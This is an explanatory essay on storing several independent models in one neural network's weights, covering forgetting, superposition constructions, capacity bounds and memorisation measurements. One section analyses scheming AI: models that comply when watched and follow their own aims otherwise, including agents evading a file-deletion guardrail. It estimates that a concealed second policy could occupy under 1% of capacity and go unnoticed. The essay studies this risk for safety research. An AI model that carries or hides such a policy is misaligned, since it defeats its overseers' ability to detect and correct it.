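# Packing several independent models into one set of neural network weights, and what it implies for the cost of a concealed second policy

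## What it means to store several models in one network

Packing several models into one neural network means storing the solutions to several tasks in a single set of weights so that each can still run separately. Engineers began doing this mainly to save memory and to let a network learn new tasks without losing old ones. Their experiments also bear on the AI safety question of whether a model that behaves well throughout training could contain a second, hidden way of behaving with little loss in performance.

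### Weights, loss and forgetting

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by stored numbers of its own, the weights, and adds up the products. With inputs x₁ to xₘ, output number j is

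yⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₘxₘ.

The layer then applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Almost everything a network has learned is stored in its weights, also called parameters. Two networks with the same layout but different weights are different models.

Training sets the weights. A task pairs a kind of input with the output the network should give for it, such as naming the digit in a scan of handwriting or predicting the next word of a Spanish text. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many examples.

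Nothing in that procedure preserves what the weights did before. Training on a second task moves them towards values that suit it, and so usually away from values that suited the first. The resulting collapse in performance on the first task is called catastrophic forgetting. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage would be mild, because the effects of many small updates on older tasks would mostly cancel out. Experiments overturned that guess, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a digit, then trained it on the "twos" (1+2 through 9+2, and 2+1 through 2+9). They varied many parts of the set-up, but training on the twos erased the earlier sums every time, according to *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting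 into positive transfer* (2021).

A network can forget one task while learning another even when it has room for both, so forgetting is not evidence that the network is full. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if the training examples are mixed together. Weights that serve both tasks exist, but training on one task after the other fails to find them.

Language models can also store several skills in one set of weights, but only while they have spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a two-million-parameter model on four exercises in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier exercises collapsed as each new one began. The forgetting disappeared when the model also rehearsed old exercises, using examples generated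 by a frozen copy of itself. But rehearsal could not help a model with no spare capacity. After they trained a six-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens (word pieces) of text per parameter, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter did not have this trade-off.

So a network that fails at two tasks may have been trained on them in the wrong order, or it may lack capacity, which is how much a network of its size can store or compute. Researchers measure capacity in parameters, in bits, or by the loss a network can reach. Training order is still a problem in larger models. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) addresses forgetting in language models of up to 12 billion parameters.

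Some remedies for catastrophic forgetting keep a single model and restrain its training. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) slowed learning on the weights that mattered most to older tasks. Packing instead stores several models in the weights of one network, called the host network, and each task comes with extra information that turns those weights into the model for that task. This information may be a key, such as a list of plus and minus signs or a permutation, which unscrambles one model from the shared weights. It may also be a mask, a list of on/off values, one per weight, that sets which weights the task uses. If four weights are 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1, the mask off-on-on-off leaves 0, 0.9, −0.5 and 0. Packing also needs a switch, which determines which stored model runs on a given input. The switch can be a person,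 a label that arrives with the input, or a computation inside the network.

### Independent models, shared features and superposed features

"One network, many tasks" can describe arrangements that have little to do with each other.

In the purest form of packing, independent models share nothing except the weights that store them. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) scrambled each model's weights with its own key and added the results together, a method known as parameter superposition. Applying a model's key to the sum recovers a slightly noisy copy of that model. If K tasks fit into L weights this way, each effectively takes up L/K weights. Such experiments measure how much of a network's capacity goes unused when it performs a single task. Packing can cause interference, the loss of performance on one task that comes from storing or learning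 another in the same weights.

Some tasks can share learned features, which are properties of the input that the network has come to detect, such as an edge, a colour or a dog's snout. Two image tasks can use the same edge detectors and differ only in what they do with them. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports evidence of such sharing. When a network was trained on one image task and then another, its lower layers stayed much the same while its higher layers changed, and restoring the higher layers' old values recovered much of the accuracy on the first task. A common design therefore gives all tasks one body and each task its own output layer. This can save many weights, but the saving depends on the tasks being similar. If a network needs few extra weights to handle flowers as well as birds, we still know little about how many it would need for a task unrelated to either.

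Many packing methods fall between the two. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) prunes a trained network by setting its least important weights to zero, then trains those weights on the next task. The new task also uses the old task's frozen weights, so it inherits the features they encode. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) changes no weights and instead learns a mask for each new task over a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. The paper reports that the choice of starting network was crucial. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to independence by learning masks over random, untrained weights.

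The word "superposition" is also confusing because interpretability researchers use it for something that happens inside a single model. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than their activations have dimensions. In one example, five features share a plane, arranged as a pentagon. This works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, so they seldom disturb one another. Elhage and colleagues also call this disturbance "interference", but they mean that one feature's activity looks faintly like another's. They mention the superposition of whole models as a closely related phenomenon, and the geometry is similar, since both rely on nearly perpendicular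 directions. But a model with overlapping features may still have only one job and one way of doing it.

### What packing can cost

The obvious alternative to packing is to keep a separate network for each task. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that this is possible if the network always knows which task it faces, and that it avoids forgetting entirely. A packed network has to do better than separate networks on performance and resources taken together, and it can fall short in five ways.

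The first measure is the network's accuracy on each task, compared with that of a separately trained network of the same design. Average accuracy can mislead because it doesn't show which tasks the network learned. With two tasks, a network that scores 100% on one and 0% on the other averages 50%, whichever task it failed.

Each added task also requires extra stored bits. A weight normally takes 32 bits, so a mask of one bit per weight adds 1/32 of the network's size, about 3.1%, for each task. Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik reported 621 megabytes for six tasks in one network, compared with 3,222 for six separate networks. The original network takes up 537 of the 621 megabytes, and five masks take up the other 84. Both totals exclude the separate output layer that each task needs. Keys vary far more in size than masks. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the most general key that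 Cheung and colleagues considered holds a million numbers, as many as a new layer, while their simplest practical key holds 1,000 signs.

Some methods also use up spare parameters. In Mallya and Lazebnik's method, each added task takes over some of the weights that pruning freed, and the network can accept no more tasks once those weights run out. Methods that apply masks to fixed weights don't use up spare weights, so they can keep adding tasks as long as there is room to store the masks.

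Storing several models in one network often adds little computation at run time. Mallya and Lazebnik count no extra computation, because the mask can be applied during the matrix multiplication. But their network can do only one task per pass, so doing three tasks on the same input takes three passes.

A network that stores several models needs a way to switch between them, and this is the requirement that reports most easily leave out. In many experiments, the researcher tells the network which task each input belongs to, both during training and afterwards. Wortsman and colleagues classify methods by whether they need this information at each stage, and they place parameter superposition among those that need it at both. Without this information, the network must infer the task from the input, which van de Ven and colleagues describe as often particularly difficult.

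Suppose an engineer wants to store two tasks, A and B, in a network of one million weights. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes up 4 megabytes, and two separate networks would take up 8. The engineer trains the network on A, sets the 500,000 smallest weights to zero, then briefly retrains the others and freezes them. The engineer then trains the 500,000 freed weights on B. A mask with one bit per weight records whether each weight belongs to A or B, which adds 125 kilobytes. If B sorts its inputs into ten categories using 1,000 numbers from the last shared layer, its output layer adds 10,000 weights, or 40 kilobytes. The total is about 4.17 megabytes, roughly half the size of two separate networks.

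That figure is accurate but leaves out most of the drawbacks. The model for task A now runs on half its weights, with whatever accuracy that allows. The model for task B could train only the other half, though it can also use A's frozen weights. There is no room for a task C unless the engineer prunes B as well. Getting both answers for one input takes two passes, and someone has to specify which task to run.

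The mask bit's role also varies by method. In the example, it only records which model each weight belongs to. If the engineer had instead left all the weights fixed and learned a mask for B, as in *Piggyback*, those million bits and the output layer would contain everything specific to B, and "one set of weights" would describe only part of what the system stores. Thirty-two such masks would take up as much room as the network.

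### Scheming and the cost of a second policy

A policy is a model's rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation. The safety question is about a concealed second policy, one that a model has but does not show during training and testing.

The best-known reason to expect a concealed second policy is scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, used the term for advanced AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, define a scheming AI by its behaviour. It acts as its developers wish when it believes they are training or testing it, and follows its own aims when it believes they are not. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) applies the word to covert misalignment generally, including coding agents that get round a guardrail against deleting files. The definition by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues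 is the useful one for thinking about cost, because it involves two ways of behaving and something that selects between them.

Reward alone may not distinguish a schemer from an honest model. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues rewarded their model only in episodes where it was observed, so "comply always" and "comply only when watched" earn the same reward. The essay *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the point more generally: motives that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results once the model is in use. Training can therefore favour the honest model only through something other than the reward for visible behaviour.

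Carlsmith argues that schemers must do extra reasoning, such as working out that good behaviour now serves a long-term goal and checking whether it is time to defect, and that this might harm their performance in training. The literature calls these "speed costs". A policy that never runs in training could also occupy weights that would otherwise lower the loss on the training tasks. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that it would be simpler for a model to lose circuitry for situations that never arise in training.

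If storing a second policy reduces a model's performance, training might remove that policy, since each step of gradient descent would tend to repurpose the weights it uses. This argument is weaker if the second policy barely reduces performance, and developers then need another reason to believe that a well-behaved model doesn't contain one.

Packing experiments can help estimate how much network capacity a concealed second policy would use, but the comparison is imperfect. In the experiments, an engineer keeps the masks or keys in a file and usually switches between the models. A scheming model would have to store the equivalent information and do the switching with its own weights. It also would not rehearse a policy that never runs, so it could forget that policy even if the network had plenty of spare capacity. On the other hand, its two policies might need less capacity than two independent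 models, because they would presumably share a language and most of their knowledge of the world.

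## Theory: how many small networks fit inside a large one

The simplest way to pack unrelated networks is to place them side by side. A host layer of D neurons has room for D/d networks of width d, each with its own neurons. The networks cannot interfere as long as every weight between them is zero, but then almost all of the host's weights are zero. If D = 10,000 and d = 100, the host holds 100 small networks, which use one million of the 100 million weights in each layer. In principle, the other 99% could store more.

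Lucius Bushnaq, Jake Mendel and colleagues designed a method for using those weights called circuits in superposition. The host and the small networks all have L layers of the kind described earlier, with a function (the ReLU) that replaces negative results with zero. The host holds T small networks, which together have more neurons than it does, so they have to share neurons. This works only if few of them run at a time, so on any input at most z are active, where z is much smaller than D/d, and the rest receive an input of zero. The input, rather than a person or a key, determines which networks run, because it is non-zero only for the ones that should.

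### How the small networks share neurons

The construction divides the D neurons of each host layer into d blocks of D/d neurons. Every small network's first neuron goes into the first block, its second neuron into the second block, and so on. Each small neuron has S copies, each on a different host neuron in its block, and any two small networks share at most one host neuron per block. The next layer recovers the small neuron's value by averaging its copies.

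For small network t, let wₜ be its weights in a given layer, Uₜ the matrix that averages its copies from the layer before, and Eₜ the matrix that writes its results onto new copies. The host's weights are then

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T.

As in parameter superposition, the host's weights are a sum of scrambled models. The matrices E and U act as keys, but they are already multiplied into the weights, so running the network requires no separate step to apply them.

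Sharing neurons causes two kinds of error. The first, the overlap error, arises when an active network writes a value v onto a host neuron that another network also uses. The other network finds v on one of its S copies, so its average is off by v/S. Two networks share a neuron in a given block with probability of about S²d/D, since each of the S copies has a chance of S/(D/d) of landing on one of the other network's. The mean squared error is therefore

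(v/S)² × S²d/D = v²d/D.

With z active networks and values of size around 1, this is about zd/D. The average doesn't depend on the number of copies, but extra copies still limit the damage from an unlucky collision.

The second kind, the propagation error, first appears in the second layer. An inactive network should contain only zeros, but after the first layer it contains overlap error with a mean square of zd/D. Its weights are still part of the host, so they process this noise and pass it on. An active network picks up a fraction d/D of the squared noise from each of the others, and there are about T of them. The total is

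T × (d/D) × (zd/D) = zTd²/D².

The largest error in the construction depends on how many networks the host stores, even though only z of them are running. Each layer after the first adds about the same amount of this error, so the total at layer l is about (l − 1) times that amount. A single-layer model doesn't have this error, so one-layer experiments can make packing look easier than it is.

The noise would grow much faster if every neuron passed it on. To prevent this, the construction requires that a small disturbance leave an inactive small network's neurons below zero, where the ReLU removes it completely. Noise can then travel only through host neurons that an active network is using, which are a small fraction of the total.

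The 2024 version of the construction gave each small network a random subspace of the host's activations. Its calculation of how errors pass through several layers was wrong, and with random subspaces the noise grew too much from layer to layer. The 2025 version replaced the subspaces with the small, barely overlapping sets of neurons described above. It also reshuffles the sets at every layer, so that networks that share neurons in one layer don't keep sharing them in the next. The 2024 conclusion that the number of small networks grows with the number of weights in the host still holds after the correction.

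### Why parameters set the limit

For a typical active network to work, the propagation error must be much smaller than the signal, so zTd²/D² must be well below 1. If this were the only constraint, T could approach D²/(zd²).

A stricter requirement is that every small network works on every permitted input. There are roughly Tᶻ ways to choose which z networks are active, and each choice is another chance for an unusually large error. The largest of n random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations from the mean, and the logarithm of Tᶻ is z ln T. The worst squared error is thus larger than the typical one by a factor of about z ln T, which adds a second z to the condition. Ignoring logarithms and constant factors, the limit is

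T ≈ D²/(z²d²).

Multiplying both sides by d² gives Td² ≈ D²/z². The left side is the number of weights per layer in all the small networks combined, and the right side is the number per layer in the host, divided by z². If only one network runs at a time, the small networks can together have about as many weights as the host and many times as many neurons.

A more general argument also limits how many small networks fit. Each one takes some minimum number of bits to specify, and the host's weights must contain all of those bits. A better embedding might remove the logarithm or improve the constants, but it could not store more information than the weights can hold. Finding out how many bits a trained weight holds in practice requires measurement.

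With D = 10,000, d = 100 and z = 1, the formula allows 10,000 small networks. Together they have a million neurons per layer, compared with the host's 10,000, and 100 million weights per layer, the same as the host. With z = 10, the formula allows only 100 networks. The same number would fit side by side, where they would not interfere and could all run at once. Superposition therefore helps only when z² is smaller than D/d.

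The figure of 10,000 is too high. Restoring the logarithm changes the condition to T ln T = 10,000, which reduces T to about 1,400. Even then, the worst errors are about as large as the signal, and they should be much smaller.

### A second network as large as its host

The gains depend on the small networks being much narrower than the host. If d is half of D and one network runs at a time, the formula allows four networks, compared with two side by side. The formula is no longer very reliable at this ratio, however, because its derivation assumed that D/d was large. At d = 0.9D it gives 1.2 networks, and at d = D it gives one, which uses the whole host.

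The argument from information still holds when the networks are large. If two unrelated networks with D² weights per layer both make full use of their weights, together they contain 2D² weights' worth of information per layer. A host with D² weights per layer can't hold both without making at least one of them worse. If a second network of that size does fit with little loss of performance, the first must have been leaving much of its capacity unused.

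A narrower second network needs far less room, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. A network one tenth as wide as the host has 1% as many weights. If the two were placed side by side, the main network would keep 90% of the neurons but only 81% of the weights, because the 18% that connect the two would have to be zero. According to the information argument, the main network could lose as little as 1%. "Circuits in Superposition" does not show how to keep the loss that small, since it applies to many networks that are all much narrower than the host.

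### A hand-coded test

The developers tested the 2025 construction on rotations in superposition, setting the network's weights by hand. Their host had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 small networks of width 4. Each small network rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at every layer when its on/off indicator was on. Two neurons carried the vector and two carried the indicator. The allocation rule could place at most 557 networks with six copies of each small neuron.

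The host could have held 250 such networks side by side. The formula D²/(z²d²) gives 62,500 for z = 1, so the 557 networks in the test were less than 1% of the theoretical limit. Even so, the noise was hard to control. The developers compared each network's output with a trivial guess, the average answer. The average network beat this guess for the first four of five rotations when one network was active at a time, and for the first three when more were active. All 557 networks beat it for the first two rotations when one was active, but only for the first rotation when two were. With three active, at least one network failed to beat it on the first rotation.

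The failures occurred because noise suppression broke down. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on others. The developers called this a seizure. They had calculated the expected error on the assumption that seizures would not happen, so their calculations matched the measurements while the errors were small but increasingly underestimated them afterwards.

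According to one of the developers, the scheme worked when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. For this host, that means 250 networks, as many as would fit side by side. In the earlier example of D = 10,000 and d = 100, the same threshold gives 40 networks, when 100 would fit side by side. Superposition fits more networks than side-by-side placement only when the host is more than 250 times as wide as the small networks. At 1,000 times as wide, the threshold would allow 4,000 networks instead of 1,000.

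The threshold of 0.004 comes from one kind of small network and may not hold for others. The developers were testing a general method, and they note there are more efficient ways to store rotations. They also left out extra layers for cleaning up errors, which might have kept the calculation stable for longer. Still, a limit that ignores constant factors can be hundreds of times too optimistic for a network of practical size.

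### Storing is cheaper than computing

Networks can store far more values than they can compute with. If the host only had to store the small networks' activations and read them out, the developers estimate that T could reach about (1/d)e^(D/(8zd)), which grows exponentially with the width of the host. For single features (d = 1), with D = 10,000 and ten active at once (z = 10), this is about 10⁵⁴, compared with a limit of one million for computing.

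Neither formula gives an exact count. For D = 10,000, d = 100 and z = 1, the storage formula gives about 2,700 networks and the computing formula gives 10,000, although a network can't compute with values it can't store. The storage limit grows much faster with D. Doubling D multiplies the storage limit by about 270,000 and the computing limit by 4.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how wide a stored vector must be for a further layer to read logical combinations from it. They considered m on/off features, of which k are on at once, and asked for the AND of every pair, which is true when both features are on. For a million features with ten on, their leading-order formulas give a width between about 1,400 and 2,600, depending on how one counts errors and sets the thresholds. That is very narrow for a vector that encodes 500 billion pairs. But the width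 leaves out the readout units, and because each pair needs its own, those 500 billion units account for most of the network's size.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower bound on the number of bits a network's weights must contain. They considered a fixed network design whose weights determine which task it performs. For example, a design that can put 1,000 inputs into any order needs different weights for each of the 1,000! possible orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,500. The argument does not depend on the activation function or on how the neurons are connected.

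The same reasoning covers networks that compute a chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs. Specifying the list takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A network with a constant number of layers, n neurons in each and a constant number of bits per weight has on the order of n² bits available, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n ANDs. Adler and Shavit showed that the bound holds even if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed share, below half, of the relevant inputs.

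They also built a network that comes close to the bound, using about √m′ log m′ neurons. For each AND, it routes both inputs to the same randomly chosen set of neurons and subtracts 1, so those neurons stay on only if both inputs are on. It then averages over the set to dilute the noise from other ANDs, and applies a threshold to remove what is left. Because the results are exact, one such network can feed another without errors building up. The basic version allows only two inputs to be on at once. Allowing v inputs increases the network's size by a factor of about v2ᵛ log m, where m is the number of inputs. For ten inputs, v2ᵛ is already 10,240. The penalty for simultaneous activity is much milder in circuits in superposition, at z², but both constructions work only if most of what they store is inactive.

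Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, 2024) studied a network that computes the AND of every pair of m features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. In their design, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and switches on if at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons that read both members of a pair gives the AND of that pair, with a small error. The number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the inputs are in superposition.

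For deeper calculations, Hänni and colleagues alternate these layers with error-correction layers, which clean up the encoding of the on/off values. A network of width d can then simulate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, as long as few of the circuit's values are on at any time. This correction relies on values being either on or off, so it would not work directly for a rotating vector, which can point in any direction.

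Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that computing every pair with so few neurons is consistent with Adler and Shavit's bound, because the two results concern different tasks. "Every pair" is one fixed task, so the weights need not specify which pairs to compute, whereas the bound applies to a design that must handle any list of pairs. For deep circuits, Adler and Shavit's construction achieves near-quadratic capacity, more than Hänni and colleagues' d^1.5. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes this capacity to thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues doubt that exact readouts are the whole explanation, since the two results also differ in the tasks and inputs they cover.

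They also warn against reading these formulas as practical estimates. In the simplest version of the every-pair network, the required width includes a factor of (log m)^8, which is about 25 billion for a million features. If the unknown constant were 1, an error tolerance of 0.1 would raise the width to 2.5 trillion neurons, compared with 500 billion for a network with one neuron per pair.

### From constructions to trained networks

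The lower bounds apply to trained networks as well as hand-built ones, because they count the information in the weights, however it got there. But they limit what a design can do across a whole family of tasks, and Shi and colleagues point out that one particular function may need much less. A second behaviour with a short description might therefore need little extra capacity, although an unrelated second network with arbitrary weights would need the full amount set by the bounds.

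The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that gradient descent will find them. The evidence from small trained networks is mixed. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which a network with 50 neurons learned to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the set-up, which mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others. The advantage disappeared without that mixing.

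A follow-up by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which the same survey reviews, removed the mixing and varied the loss. Under the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network learned to share neurons between features. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. The outputs were too small, with slopes averaging about 81% of the correct value. So gradient descent can find a shared solution, but in this experiment it did so only when the loss heavily penalised dropping a feature.

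Networks trained on logical tasks give similarly limited support. Adler and Shavit report that small networks trained by gradient descent were later found to use their routing method, which sends both inputs of an AND to the same neurons. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy network trained on the every-pair task did not approach the theoretical limits, although the experiment restricted only the number of neurons and allowed ample parameters.

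Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights lets someone read off the AND of every pair of features. Finding such a feature in a trained network therefore does not show that later layers use it, let alone that the network contains a second model.

The researchers who developed circuits in superposition doubt that today's language models come near the limit of one independent circuit per weight. One of them reports very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, into separate components. Layers rarely seemed to have more components than neurons. If that holds up, large models may store so many facts partly because the facts are not independent. A model that links both "the Eiffel Tower" and "the capital of France" to Paris can use some of the same neurons for both.

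## Measurements of how much information weights can hold

Each weight of a neural network normally takes up 16 or 32 bits of memory, but training stores far less information in it. This smaller amount, the weight's capacity, limits how much can be packed into the network. Researchers measure capacity by training a model on data with a known information content, counting how many bits of the data the model can reproduce, and dividing by its number of parameters.

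### Memorising random data

The data should be random, because a model can reproduce a regular pattern without memorising examples of it. For instance, a model that answers 312 + 459 correctly may have memorised that sum or learned to add. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues ruled out this kind of learning by training models on sequences of 64 random tokens. The models were small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities and so took 11 bits to specify, which gives 704 bits per sequence.

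To count what a model had stored, they treated it as a compression program. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, a program can use that prediction to encode the token in −log₂ p bits. The weights supply the rest of the 11 bits, so

bits stored = the sum over all tokens of (11 + log₂ p).

A token guessed at random has p = 1/2,048 and adds nothing to the sum. A token with p = 1/2 adds 10 bits, and a token with p = 1 adds all 11.

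Models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits they memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, this limit was about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. The limit grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights doubled the model's size in memory but raised its average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

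Morris and colleagues estimated capacity from models of about 20 million parameters or fewer. They used two larger models, with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, to test a formula that predicts, from capacity and dataset size, how well an outsider can tell whether a text was in the training data. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Where the formula predicted 0.75, the 124-million-parameter model scored 0.66 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.71. The other predictions were within 0.03 of the measured scores. This is indirect evidence that the capacity estimate holds at larger sizes.

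Once models trained on ordinary web text were full, their memory of individual passages declined and they got better at predicting text they had not seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to memorise each passage has to store what the passages have in common. Full models still memorised some unusual passages. A 20-million-parameter model, trained on more English text than it could memorise, could reproduce an entire Japanese passage from a single token. Of the 20 passages it had memorised best, 17 contained text in languages other than English.

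### Memorising facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of facts instead of random strings. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, all drawn at random from fixed lists. Together with gender, these details contain 47.6 bits per person. The name adds about 7 bits if there are a million people and 160 million possible names, so the data for a million people contain about 55 million bits.

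The models read this information as short biographies in English. Allen-Zhu and Li measured only how well a model predicted the names and details, not stock phrases such as "was born on". They also checked that models could use the facts in other ways. After further training on questions about half of the people, most models could answer the same questions about the other half.

Storage per parameter depended on how often each fact appeared in training. After 1,000 exposures, in the same or different wording, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit. The pattern held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep and narrow or shallow and wide. At 2 bits per parameter, the million biographies would fit in a model with about 27 million parameters.

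Weights that are idle most of the time can store almost as much information as weights in constant use. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a mixture-of-experts model, which divides parts of the network into blocks and runs only some of them on each token. The model used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity per parameter was just 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's.

Other training data can affect a network's capacity more than its design does. When seven-eighths of the text described people who almost never reappeared, capacity for the useful biographies, seen 100 times each in training, fell by a factor of 20. Placing a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. A trained model may therefore store far less than its weights could hold.

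### Why the estimates differ

The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits could come partly from the amount of training. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. A dataset just large enough to fill their 6.9-million-parameter model would have been repeated more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies.

The two studies also counted different things. Morris and colleagues counted every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li didn't count the capacity their models used to learn to read and write English sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li also left out the parameters for unused vocabulary, so they counted GPT-2 Small as 88 million parameters instead of 124 million. That doesn't explain the gap, because including them would have made their estimate even lower.

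A more recent experiment suggests that longer training alone would not close the gap. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with one token per item. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and searched widely for the best training settings, but found only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets. However, they required the model to get every fact right, whereas the random-token method also counts partial memory.

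Their headline result is that the necessary width grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but width alone doesn't show the size of the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A network 19 neurons wide memorised 49,920 facts with only about 4,600 parameters outside this table. The table held 19 numbers for each of 16,640 items, which made up 99% of the network's parameters. Each new item added three facts of 14 bits each, or 42 bits, and 19 parameters to store them in, which is 2.2 bits per parameter.

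Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, confirmed that the embeddings can hold the facts while the other layers only look them up. They froze a trained network's main processing layer and replaced the embeddings with ones for a new set of facts. The layer retrieved the new facts without retraining.

All these figures are lower bounds, since better training might have found weights that store more. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the width a network needed grew roughly as the number of facts to the power of 0.75, much faster than logarithmically. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same method to another family of small transformers, which had to memorise random labels, and found about 0.785 bits per parameter, so the figure of 3.6 bits does not hold for all transformers.

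### Obscure facts in large models

Researchers can't train a commercial language model on random data to measure its capacity, but they can roughly estimate its size from its knowledge of obscure facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. Some asked for the year an institution was founded, and others for the field of a little-cited computer scientist and one example of their work. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them.

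Li tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91% of the variation between models. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use at a time, as expected from the biography experiments. Newer models were not clearly more accurate than older ones of the same size, even though they reason much better. The test shows that models keep storing more facts as they grow, far beyond the sizes in the laboratory experiments, but it doesn't measure bits per parameter.

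### A trillion-parameter example

Suppose a host network has one trillion parameters and must also hold an unrelated second model one hundredth its size, with both models full.

| | Parameters | Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host network | 1 trillion | 2 trillion bits (250 GB) | 3.6 trillion bits (450 GB) |
| Second model | 10 billion | 20 billion bits (2.5 GB) | 36 billion bits (4.5 GB) |
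| Second model's share | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The share is 1% in both cases because the bits per parameter cancel out. This agrees with the theoretical limit, which depends on the number of parameters. The share would be smaller if the second model were not filled to capacity.

The share would be larger if the host had to memorise every digit of the second model's weights. At 16 bits each, 10 billion weights come to 160 billion bits, or between 4.4% and 8% of the host's capacity. But most of those digits don't matter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models' weights from 16 bits to 8 with almost no loss of knowledge, although rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

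A second model that used 1% of a trillion-parameter model's capacity would hold at least 20 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits. An outsider would still struggle to notice the missing 1%. Li's estimates of model size have a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction, which is too wide to reveal so small a loss.

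### Facts, policies and full memories

These measurements show how many arbitrary facts a network can store, but a policy can have a very short description. For example, "Answer in French if the question is in French" is one sentence long and applies to every question.

Training by reward also gives a model little information to store. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that each attempt at a problem supplies about one bit, since the reward only indicates whether the answer was right. Its run of 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, could therefore teach a model at most about 320,000 bits, which 160,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a model's score on school maths from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters. Such small changes can work because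 the model already has most of the skills it needs. A second policy that draws on the host's existing skills could likewise take up much less than 1% of the host's capacity.

However, memory tests measure only recall, and a network can store far more values than it can compute with. A second policy that needed its own complex calculations could cause interference even if the host had plenty of room to store it.

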